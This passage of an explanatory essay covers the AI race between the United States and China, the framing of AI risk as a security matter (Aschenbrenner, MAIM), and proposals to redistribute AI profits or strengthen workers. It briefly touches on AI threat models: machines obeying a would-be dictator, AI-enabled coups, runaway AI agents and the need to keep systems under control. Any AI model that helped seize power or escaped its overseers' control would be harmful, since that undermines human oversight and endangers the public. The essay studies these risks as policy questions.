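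If companies shared the public's values, with a rival's safe victory worth 95, a company that kept its word could expect 97.5 and one that cheated only 92. The agreement would then need much less policing. Changing what owners stand to lose could therefore make a treaty easier to keep, and a treaty would protect the first company or country to change its owners' incentives.

Public ownership brings these benefits only if the public owner doesn't regard its rival as an enemy. Soviet weapons laboratories had no investors to satisfy, but their government's enmity (e) towards the United States was close to the maximum. An American state laboratory racing a Chinese one could end up with a higher e than Google and OpenAI have now.

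## AI risk as a national security matter

How bitterly two governments compete over AI depends partly on what their officials think is at stake. Officials who see AI as a matter of national survival might impose controls that no company would accept voluntarily, but they might also drop controls that could let a rival get ahead. Some people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe want national security agencies to take charge of it. Critics from both AI ethics and AI safety think this would make a catastrophe more likely.

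### How a danger becomes a security issue

The terrorist attacks of September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and American road crashes killed about 42,000 that year, but only the attacks led to wars, mass surveillance and detention without trial. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde tried to explain such differences through securitisation, the process in which people present an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable.

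Securitisation begins when a speaker, usually someone with authority, names a threat and something valuable it could destroy, which the theory calls the referent object. The speaker then has to persuade an audience, which may be a parliament, an army or the public. If the audience agrees, it will accept exceptional measures it would normally reject. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares the speaker's words to a promise or a bet, because saying them changes the situation. But Stritzel (2007) notes that Buzan and Wæver count only successful attempts, so by their definition a president who declares an emergency and gets no support has not securitised anything.

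The theory explains why a government treats something as an emergency and leaves open whether the government is right. It is less helpful for understanding people whose fears officials ignore, such as those afraid of police surveillance. E-International Relations' *Does Security exist outside of the speech act?* criticises the usual version of the theory for focusing on political leaders.

### The case for bringing in the state

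In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to follow soon after.

Aschenbrenner's case for state involvement starts with military power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay's chapter on China, he recalls the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a billion automated scientists could open a similar gap within a few years. The leading country might even be able to find and disable a rival's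 nuclear submarines and missile launchers, in which case the rival's nuclear weapons would no longer deter it.

In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expects China to compete with the United States to build superintelligence. He notes that China built about as much new electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total, and he thinks American laboratories are so poorly guarded that Chinese spies could steal their methods or their finished models. He warns that a dictator with superintelligence could replace his police and soldiers with machines that never refuse an order. "AI-Enabled Coups" (Davidson et al., 2025) raises the same concern about presidents and chief executives.

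Aschenbrenner also argues for a large lead on safety grounds. He thinks developers may need to stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control their systems. A country with a two-year lead could do that and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind. He calls hopes for a safety treaty with China "fanciful", since either side might gain a permanent advantage by breaking it. He wants democracies to get well ahead and then set the rules for everyone else.

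Parts of Aschenbrenner's case hold up without his forecast. A government can defend a laboratory against foreign spies better than a company can, and voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI. But Lawfare pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, so he stood to gain if others believed it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also want governments to treat AI as a security issue, but they doubt that one country could safely pull ahead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Eric Schmidt used to run Google. When the paper was published, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which sold AI services to the US military.

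Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government could start by hacking the rival's project, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try for dominance. They would combine deterrence with efforts to strengthen American industry and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, who might use it to hack infrastructure or design a virus.

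The threat of sabotage deters a state from seeking dominance only if sabotage usually succeeds. Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and the present balance at 0, and would lose 40 if rivals wrecked its project. If rivals succeed with probability q, the state's expected gain from trying is 100(1 − q) − 40q, which is negative only when q is above about 71%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think deterrence could slow both sides for a while, which they prefer to a race, but they doubt it could stop progress permanently and warn that it could lead to war. If better computer security cut the chance of successful hacking from 80% to 30%, a government that still wanted to deter its rival would have to threaten missile strikes. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, because the security that keeps a model away from terrorists can also protect it from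 the sabotage on which deterrence depends.

The table compares the two proposals with the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

| Part | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A former OpenAI researcher | An AI safety researcher and two technology executives | A campaign group and its signatories |
| Threat | China or another dictatorship with superintelligence | Any state that seeks dominance, and terrorists with capable AI | Superintelligence itself |
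| Thing to be protected | The United States and its democratic allies | National security and the balance of power | Humanity |
| Main audience | American officials and the AI industry | American officials | The public and governments |
| Exceptional measures | A government project and a race for a long lead | Threats of sabotage, with controls on chips and models | A prohibition until it is safe and the public wants it |

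### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that companies and AI safety organisations use talk of an arms race and existential risk to justify lowering ordinary safety standards for military AI.

Engineers usually judge a dangerous system against a risk threshold, a level of risk above which someone has to act. Khlaaf and West trace the practice to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima and thought President Truman was right to use it. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. An engineer can estimate how often a reactor will fail and how many people will die, but whether the electricity is worth those deaths depends on what the public values. Starr therefore thought that experts in a democracy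 should stop at the estimate, and he considered it a sign of autocracy when they also made the decision.

Starr also saw that people don't simply add up harm. One worker disabled for a year loses as many days in total as 365 workers disabled for one day each, but many people think the single worker's loss is worse, because each further day harms her more. Starr observed that armies and autocracies tend to judge harm by the loss to society as a whole, while democracies also consider what happens to each person.

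According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies now both measure the risk and decide to accept it. They borrow engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but define them so loosely that outsiders can't verify the results. They also argue that the military must adopt AI quickly or China will get ahead. The military might therefore deploy an unreliable system for choosing targets, although under the Defense Department's own safety standard engineers should eliminate hazards where they can. Such a system could kill civilians and soldiers, and enemies could exploit its flaws, so the country might end up weaker.

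This criticism applies much better to some parts of AI safety than to others. The Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop. Taken literally, estimates of existential risk also justify stricter standards. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone within twenty years equals about 5,000 expected deaths a year per million people, or fifty times his limit. People who believe that estimate have a reason to lower standards only if they also think a rival will build the technology regardless.

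Starr's distinction doesn't guarantee caution either. Voters can elect a government that openly prefers speed, and its decision would be dangerous but still democratic. Khlaaf and West could answer that voters have never had a proper debate about how many deaths from military AI are acceptable.

### Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

Other critics share Aschenbrenner's fear of superintelligence but reject his remedy. They draw on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who in 2023 compared ten attempts to get the great powers to act on threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and global warming. Sears found that these attempts tended to fail when officials were more concerned with threats to their own nation than with threats to humanity. A government that wants to protect its nation builds weapons, keeps secrets and tries to stay ahead, but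 protecting humanity may require it to accept limits on itself.

In 2024 an existential-risk researcher applied this argument to *Situational Awareness*. He objected that Aschenbrenner treats China, more than superintelligence, as the enemy, dismisses a pause with hardly any argument, and helps to create the race he describes. If China's leaders believed an American project would soon be able to disable their nuclear weapons, they would have a reason to attack before it was finished. In terms of the race models, warnings about China encourage racing because they make losing look worse, while warnings about AI itself favour a pause because they make disaster look worse.

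A country that leads the race may also find it hard to slow down for safety. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but it continued after the Allies learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government to stop for six months because its scientists are worried, even though it has spent enormous sums on winning.

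Aschenbrenner's chapter cites nuclear weapons as proof that America can lead first and make the rules afterwards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, some of which suggest otherwise. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz describes, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Their account counts against relying on a lead and gives some support to the idea behind MAIM.

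Sears's thesis has problems too. He defines an attempt as failed when someone with a reasonable claim to authority warns of a threat to humanity and states don't do enough to reduce it, so failure leaves people in danger by definition. His further claim that putting the nation first causes failure is hard to prove, because rivalry between states could cause both. No country stood to gain a military advantage from the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and companies could develop substitutes, so officials may have had little reason to treat the ozone hole as a national contest. Sears also counts the treaty on biological weapons as a partial success, even though the Soviet Union cheated on it.

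Some people in AI safety also defend Aschenbrenner's approach on practical grounds. They doubt that the great powers will cooperate, and think Republican politicians are more likely to listen to security officials than to campaigners for a pause. His critics reply that governments deal with most technologies through ordinary politics, using technical standards, tests and legal duties, and could do much of this for AI without declaring an emergency.

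### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He describes the thinking behind deregulation as "win first, tidy up later", and argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down a lot, and arriving first brings more security than careless deployment takes away.

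Abiri's best evidence is that America's lead over China in AI has shrunk. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the top American model was 9.3% ahead of the top Chinese one in January 2024 but only 1.7% ahead in February 2025. This happened even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Ideas spread through open models, published research, theft and staff who change jobs. Abiri also cites an exam-style test on which the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but that exaggerates the convergence, because two models that both get nearly everything right can't be far apart.

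Later figures suggest some gap remains. In September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and Xiaomi said its best open model scored 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, so we can't tell from them whether the lead has grown.

Aschenbrenner could accept all of Abiri's evidence about copying, since the risk of copying is why he wants laboratories guarded. He also thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI greatly speeds up its own development. Abiri accepts that a short lead might be worth the risk if it brought a decisive advantage, so they disagree mainly about how sudden the change would be.

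Much of the research that Abiri cites on the burden of regulation concerns environmental rules, which have usually had little effect on companies' competitiveness. This is only a rough guide to AI. A required month of testing could delay a release by a month, which would matter far more to a country with a two-month lead than to one with a two-year lead. His argument about careless deployment is stronger. If a government stopped requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, anyone who stole an advanced model would find it easier to make a biological weapon.

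Companies have cited the race with China to ask for lighter regulation. In 2025 OpenAI told the Trump administration that state laws could undermine national security, and Anthropic asked it to remove barriers to rapid deployment. The Chinese government also relaxed some rules, apparently because of the race. In July 2023 it dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, but it kept political control through security assessments and demands that content reflect "core socialist values".

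### What governments mean by safety

Governments that wanted to protect humanity together would need some agreement about what they were protecting it from. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for such agreement in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China. Their sources included the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Their program moved a window of fifteen words or terms through the texts and counted which terms appeared in it together. It then calculated how strongly each pair, x and y, was connected:

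NPMI = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log₂P(x,y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 1 means the terms always appear together, and 0 means they appear together as often as chance would predict. If "safety" is in 10% of windows, "health" in 5% and both in 4%, the score is about 0.65.

"Safety" was most strongly connected to "health" in the EU's texts (0.52), to "robustness" in the American texts (0.38), and to "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They believe the three are regulating different things under the same name, which makes coordination very hard even when everyone wants it.

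The American result is weakly supported. "Robustness" appeared in only 15 windows, and because the windows overlap, a single use of a word is counted in 15 of them, so the word probably occurred once. Guo and Zhang don't report how many documents they used. Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Part of the difference between countries comes from language, since Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Even if the three governments understand safety differently, they could still cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed on most political questions, but both wanted fewer countries to have nuclear weapons.

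### What security framing has done so far

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It wanted the institute to concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse images, not on bias or freedom of speech. This excluded much of what AI ethics researchers study. But the institute kept testing advanced models and found that their hacking abilities were improving quickly, which gave governments a reason to be careful.

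Anthropic had often appealed to national security before the Trump administration used security powers against it. In 2023, as Abiri recounts, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would only hand power to adversaries. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded permission to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company sued.

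The department's demand is the kind of pressure on safety standards that Khlaaf and West fear, though here a company that talks a lot about existential risk resisted it. Starr's distinction helps separate the two issues. Anthropic said that current AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and estimating reliability is a job for experts. How closely a state may watch its own citizens is a question for the public, and Congress has a better claim to answer it than a company or a government department. A supplier can still refuse to sell a service it considers harmful.

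Concern about security can also lead rivals to cooperate. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced both a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country may build. Trump said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*.

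The choice between protecting a nation and protecting humanity also helps explain why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon disagreed about China at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Sanders's proposed treaty would spare people in both countries an arms race, while Bannon's plan to cut China off is meant to protect only America. Both men can support the same limits on American companies, but if someone argued that those limits help China, Bannon would have to decide whether AI or China is the worse threat. Sanders could answer that China should accept the limits too.

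### Restraint or a faster race

The clearest evidence on whether security officials can bring restraint would come from a case where safety required delay. Suppose government testers found that a new American model was dangerous while a Chinese competitor was a month behind. If security officials held the model back anyway, that would be strong evidence that they can bring restraint. If officials approved it because of the competitor, or classified the results so that nobody could object, the critics' case would be much stronger.

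Aschenbrenner's argument, like the race model, implies that whoever is well ahead will take more care, so the behavior of a government with a long lead would test both. If that government acts as the Manhattan Project did, it will go just as fast or start worrying about a new rival.

Military purchasing records would help to test Khlaaf and West's argument. Researchers could compare the error rates that military and civilian agencies accept for similar AI systems, and check whether officials cited China when they waived a standard. Much of this information is secret, so legislators or inspectors with security clearance would probably have to examine it.

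The talks between the United States and China are a public test of whether security concerns can restrain the AI race. If the two governments agree on limits and let each other verify them, security concerns will have led to an agreement that appeals to humanity's interests have not. The talks may instead make war less likely without slowing the race, if the governments only exchange reports of accidents while spending more on AI each year.

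## Worker power or redistribution of AI profits

If the race continues and nobody loses control of the technology, a few AI companies could capture a large share of the world's income while many people lose their jobs. Some reformers favour windfall redistribution, which shares very large AI profits through taxes, funds, equity stakes or pledged donations. Others favour predistribution, which changes who owns and controls assets and work before anyone earns income from them. Researchers close to AI safety wrote the best-known redistribution plan, while unions mostly want power over how employers use AI. In 2026 OpenAI called for elements of both approaches.

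### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract promising to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would then be binding. The researchers did the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and OpenAI and Open Philanthropy partly funded it.

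How much a company donates depends on its annual pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the world's total economic output. O'Keefe and colleagues treat 1% as a rough threshold for a windfall. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. The last column applies the schedule to a company whose profits equal 2% of world output, assuming for simplicity that world output is $100 trillion.

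| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates | What a company with $2 trillion in profits pays |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $100 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion on the next $900 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $200 billion on the last $1 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, because it has no profits in this band |

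The company pays $209 billion, or about 10% of its profits. Shared equally among eight billion people, that comes to $26 each a year. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should get the money. They suggest aiming for the most expected good per dollar, a clear example of the aggregative view, but they also want the public to have some say, perhaps by electing some of the people who spend it.

The 1% band lets everyone practise while the stakes are low and makes it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant to be bound. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach that band. Apple has since narrowly reached it, with a pre-tax profit of about $133 billion in its 2025 financial year, on which it would have owed less than $200 million.

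Much of the report deals with whether directors may legally sign such a promise. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's best interests. Courts there usually defer to directors' judgement but expect charitable gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the federal rule that lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of taxable income. A company bigger than the one in the table would give away well over 10%.

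O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should look at the expected cost on the day of signing. If a company has a one in 1,000 chance of ever owing $209 billion, the expected cost is $209 million, and less in today's money because the company would pay years later. In return, the company gets goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of heavy taxes or nationalisation. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay for the head of a small company even though he later made more than $5.3 billion from them.

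This argument gets weaker as a windfall gets more likely. If the chance is one in ten, the expected cost of the same promise is $21 billion, and a company that has told investors it will transform the economy would have trouble arguing in court that it expects to pay almost nothing. A structural critic would also object to listing a lower chance of being taxed as a benefit. If the pledge has that effect, it replaces a payment that voters control with one that the company designed.

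### Whether it would come too late

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. They point out that the Bell System, America's telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the government broke it up. A company whose profits alone passed 1% of world output would be far more powerful. It might get its promise overturned, find a way around it or ignore it.

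Huang and Manning also think governments would probably break up or nationalise such a company before it owed anything. This is hard to reconcile with their fear that it would be too powerful to hold to a contract. But the clause would fail in either case, because the company would either ignore its promise or no longer exist to pay.

They do understate what the clause would raise. They say that a company with profits of 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits, but under the schedule it would donate about 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of its profits. The company would still keep about 82% of the money and all of the control, so the correction doesn't answer their main objection.

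They would rather help more people own shares in AI companies, strengthen the bargaining position of people whose labour goes into AI, pool computing power between countries, and support tools that extend what workers can do. They accept that redistribution may also be necessary.

### The case for worker power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology doesn't raise wages automatically. Wages depend on how much one more worker would add, which can fall even while output per worker rises. If a supermarket replaces eight of its ten cashiers with self-checkouts, the remaining two each serve far more customers, but the supermarket has no reason to hire another cashier or raise their pay. British wages hardly rose in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and Johnson think ordinary people shared in the gains later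 because new industries needed their labor and they had gained unions and the vote.

*Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, calls for laws requiring employers to tell staff when they use AI and to consult them, or even negotiate with them, before introducing it. Unions would get new bargaining rights, and workers would sit on company boards. A levy would finance personal funds that people who change jobs often or have no union could spend on union membership, training or legal help.

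The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, makes similar demands. It also warns in *AI in the Workplace* that surveillance software can alert managers when somebody says the word "union". Employers could therefore use AI to weaken the unions that workers need to bargain over AI.

These rights give workers very different amounts of power. Notice gives a worker time to look for another job. A right to negotiate lets her union demand something in return and strike if the employer refuses. In Germany, works councils elected by employees have had a say since 1972 over technology that can monitor staff. An employer that can't reach agreement with the council has to go to a conciliation board.

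Board seats for workers may do less than their supporters hope. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded just before and after a 1994 reform, which ended a requirement for some new companies to give workers a third of the seats. Companies with worker directors invested more, but wages were about the same. A minority of worker directors can learn about an AI project early and argue against it, but the shareholders' directors can still outvote them.

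American states have started to legislate too. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. In 2025, California's legislature passed a ban on disciplining or firing people based solely on software's decision. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notice rules were too broad, and its sponsor, Jerry McNerney, introduced a revised version in 2026. Such a ban would help a worker whom software wrongly marks as lazy, because a person would have to review her case, but it wouldn't stop a manager from deciding to replace her whole department with AI.

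### What workers and citizens can withhold

Suppose a claims handler adds $100,000 a year to an insurer's income and could earn $40,000 elsewhere. If the insurer can't replace her, the two have $60,000 to divide, and an even split gives her a wage of $70,000. Then AI becomes able to do her job for $80,000 a year. The insurer would now make $20,000 without her, so there is only $40,000 to divide and her wage falls to $60,000. If the AI costs $50,000, her wage is $45,000. Once it costs less than $40,000, the insurer won't match what she could earn elsewhere, and she leaves. A union can win her a bigger share of the money to be divided, but it can't do much once the AI costs less than $40,000, because there is nothing left to divide.

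Now suppose every job has been lost in the same way, and the state pays each citizen $20,000 a year out of a tax on AI. A government that halves the payment saves $10,000 per person. If people still had jobs, they could respond with a strike that cost the treasury, say, $12,000 per person in lost taxes, and the government would lose money by making the cut. People without jobs can't strike, so the government keeps the whole saving. This is the intelligence curse that Drago and Laine describe.

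People without jobs could still vote, and Alaska's experience gives some idea of how much power that would give them. The state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half the money, cutting the dividend from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled that the legislature didn't have to follow the old formula, and the legislature has mostly paid less than the formula amount since. Alaska's voters have kept the dividend but haven't been able to protect its size, even though they still work and so are better placed than the people in the example.

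A fund that owns voting shares has more bargaining power than someone who only receives payments, because it can vote against a merger or a director. Citizens gain that power only if they control the fund.

### The proposals of 2026

In April OpenAI published a policy paper on preparing for superintelligence. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* summarises its proposals. A public wealth fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens. Employees would get a formal role in deciding how their employer uses AI, and unions and employers would test a 32-hour week at full pay. The paper also proposes higher taxes on top earners' capital gains.

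The paper doesn't settle who would pay into the fund. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, recalls Sam Altman's older idea that companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. A fund that never sold its shares would own half of each company after about 28 years.

OpenAI has promised very little. It calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and offers research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The newsletter article *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* compares the credits to a coupon for OpenAI's own store. A critic in Tech Policy Press objects that OpenAI's paper takes strong workers' rights for granted. That is a serious gap in the United States, where only about one worker in ten belongs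 to a union.

Politicians then went further than OpenAI had. On 5 June Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make Americans partners in the AI revolution, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. On 18 June Sanders introduced a much more detailed proposal, a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The threshold is $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026), and Newsday reports that any company that reached it later would also have to pay.

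The stock would go into a fund run by seven commissioners, whom the president would nominate and the Senate confirm. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in its release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the commissioners would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, and paying out 5% of that a year would give everyone in America just over $1,000.

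Paying out 5% may be optimistic. AI companies spend heavily on data centres and many pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments. Norway aims to spend about 3% of its oil fund each year, and at that rate Americans would get around $600. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund and people's payments would still shrink.

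The bill requires much more of companies than the Windfall Clause does, and far sooner. Its requirements also take effect more abruptly. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Clause's schedule so that earning slightly more never triggers a sudden large payment, whereas under the bill a start-up whose sales grew from $199 million to $201 million would lose half its stock. Investors who expected that might put less money into young companies or split them up.

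Public ownership also gives the public an interest in the companies' growth. If every household gets $1,000 a year from AI profits, a long pause in development could shrink those payments, and a government that owned half of OpenAI would lose billions by holding back an unsafe model. Sanders wants the commission to be able to slow AI down. It might be less willing to do so if the president who chose its members had promised voters bigger payments.

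Americans seem to support public ownership of AI company stock, at least as one survey described it. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 adults about legislation that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 64% among a randomly chosen half who read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and 69% among the rest, who read only that "a Senator" had. News reports have mostly led with the 69% figure.

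The question gave neither group a neutral option and mentioned no costs or objections. Only 21% to 24% were strongly in favour. But Verasight found that 48% of Republicans backed the plan even with Sanders's name attached. A more demanding survey would measure how many people still agreed after being told that the shares might lose value and that the president would nominate the commissioners.

### Why the unions disagree

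Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, was sceptical of equity stakes when Eleanor Mueller of Semafor interviewed her in June. She said they had not "necessarily been our vision" of how the economy could work better for working people. She agreed when Mueller suggested that Shuler cared less about the returns than about how companies create them. Shuler planned to concentrate on state laws and elections instead.

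Mueller had asked her about Trump's version a week before Sanders introduced his bill, and part of her answer was that Trump's schemes of this kind never seem to materialise. So the interview doesn't show that the AFL-CIO opposes Sanders's fund, though it fits the worker-power view that a share of the profits is a poor substitute for a say over the work.

Unions are more openly divided over the data centres that AI needs. In March Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data centre construction until federal safeguards are in place. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) lists unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants among the bill's supporters. About half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions stood beside Sanders in April when he asked Congress for a moratorium, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Growth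 of data centers and AI expose tensions in organized labor* (2026). The building trades unions, which represent more than three million workers in the United States and Canada, want the construction jobs. Shuler told Mueller that she would not support a moratorium.

Building trades unions can sway state politics. In Maine, unions withdrew their support from a bill to study limits on data centres after legislators added a temporary ban, and the governor vetoed the bill. Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, resented hearing politicians dismiss the construction jobs as temporary. "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," he said in E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

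The split depends as much on when each group is needed as on what its members believe. Electricians are scarce and AI companies are in a hurry, so electricians can demand a lot now. Once a data centre is running, it employs few people, and the AI it runs may do a nurse's paperwork or an office worker's whole job. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public opposition has put construction unions in a good position to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits. The unions could use that position for other workers as well as their own members, but they would have to risk delaying jobs that their members need.

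### What bargaining has won so far

The best-known contract on AI came out of the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which lasted 148 days. Under the agreement, studios could not make writers use AI, had to tell them if they were given AI-generated material, and could not reduce their pay or credit because AI had contributed. The agreement did not stop studios from training AI on scripts.

Other unions have won different terms. Casino workers in Las Vegas negotiated severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if they lose their jobs to technology. Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts closed their ports for three days in October 2024, and later got a contract with a 62% pay rise over six years and a ban on fully automated terminals. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* describes how the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA is campaigning against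 AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the news site Politico had broken its contract with the union by launching two AI tools without proper notice or human oversight, which suggests such terms can be enforced.

Workers can also bargain for AI profits directly. In September 2025 the union at SK Hynix, a South Korean company whose memory chips go into AI servers, won a deal that puts 10% of annual operating profit into bonuses. The company in the Windfall Clause example would have to earn $2 trillion a year before it gave away a similar share. Tilo (2026) reports in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* that workers at Samsung Electronics called off an 18-day strike in 2026 after the government intervened. But the SK Hynix bonuses go only to employees of a very successful chip maker, and not to workers such as the Kenyan data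 labellers who helped to train the models on those servers.

It is much harder to tell whether AI clauses have saved jobs. The writers' union counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the season that began in 2023 than in the season before. The strike had interrupted production and studios were cutting back on streaming series, so AI was probably not the main cause. The drop does show that a contract can control how a studio uses AI without making it commission any programmes. Comparing similar jobs with and without an AI clause over several years would be a better test.

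### Whether AI is already costing young people jobs

In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported, using American payroll records, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement across the workforce. They had earlier found a gap even among people at the same company, so a general slump at technology companies can't easily explain all of it.

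Some evidence points the other way. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects larger than about 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT existed. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which led many companies that employ programmers to stop hiring.

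Both of those studies are older than the August figures and cover weaker AI, so they can't rule out a recent effect. An average for all workers can also hide a large loss among the youngest. But a gap between exposed and less exposed jobs doesn't measure unemployment, because some workers may have taken other jobs. If AI is causing the gap, it should widen fastest where employers adopt AI most, and should not close when interest rates fall and hiring recovers.

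The gap matters for unions even if it is small. Drago and Laine predicted that companies would stop hiring juniors before laying anyone off. A contract that bans layoffs protects current employees, but graduates who were never hired aren't union members and have nobody to bargain for them. Unions could ask for a minimum number of trainees, though their current members might prefer higher pay.

### Slow and fast automation

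How well each remedy works depends on how far automation goes.

| Remedy | If automation is slow and partial | If automation is nearly total |
|---|---|---|
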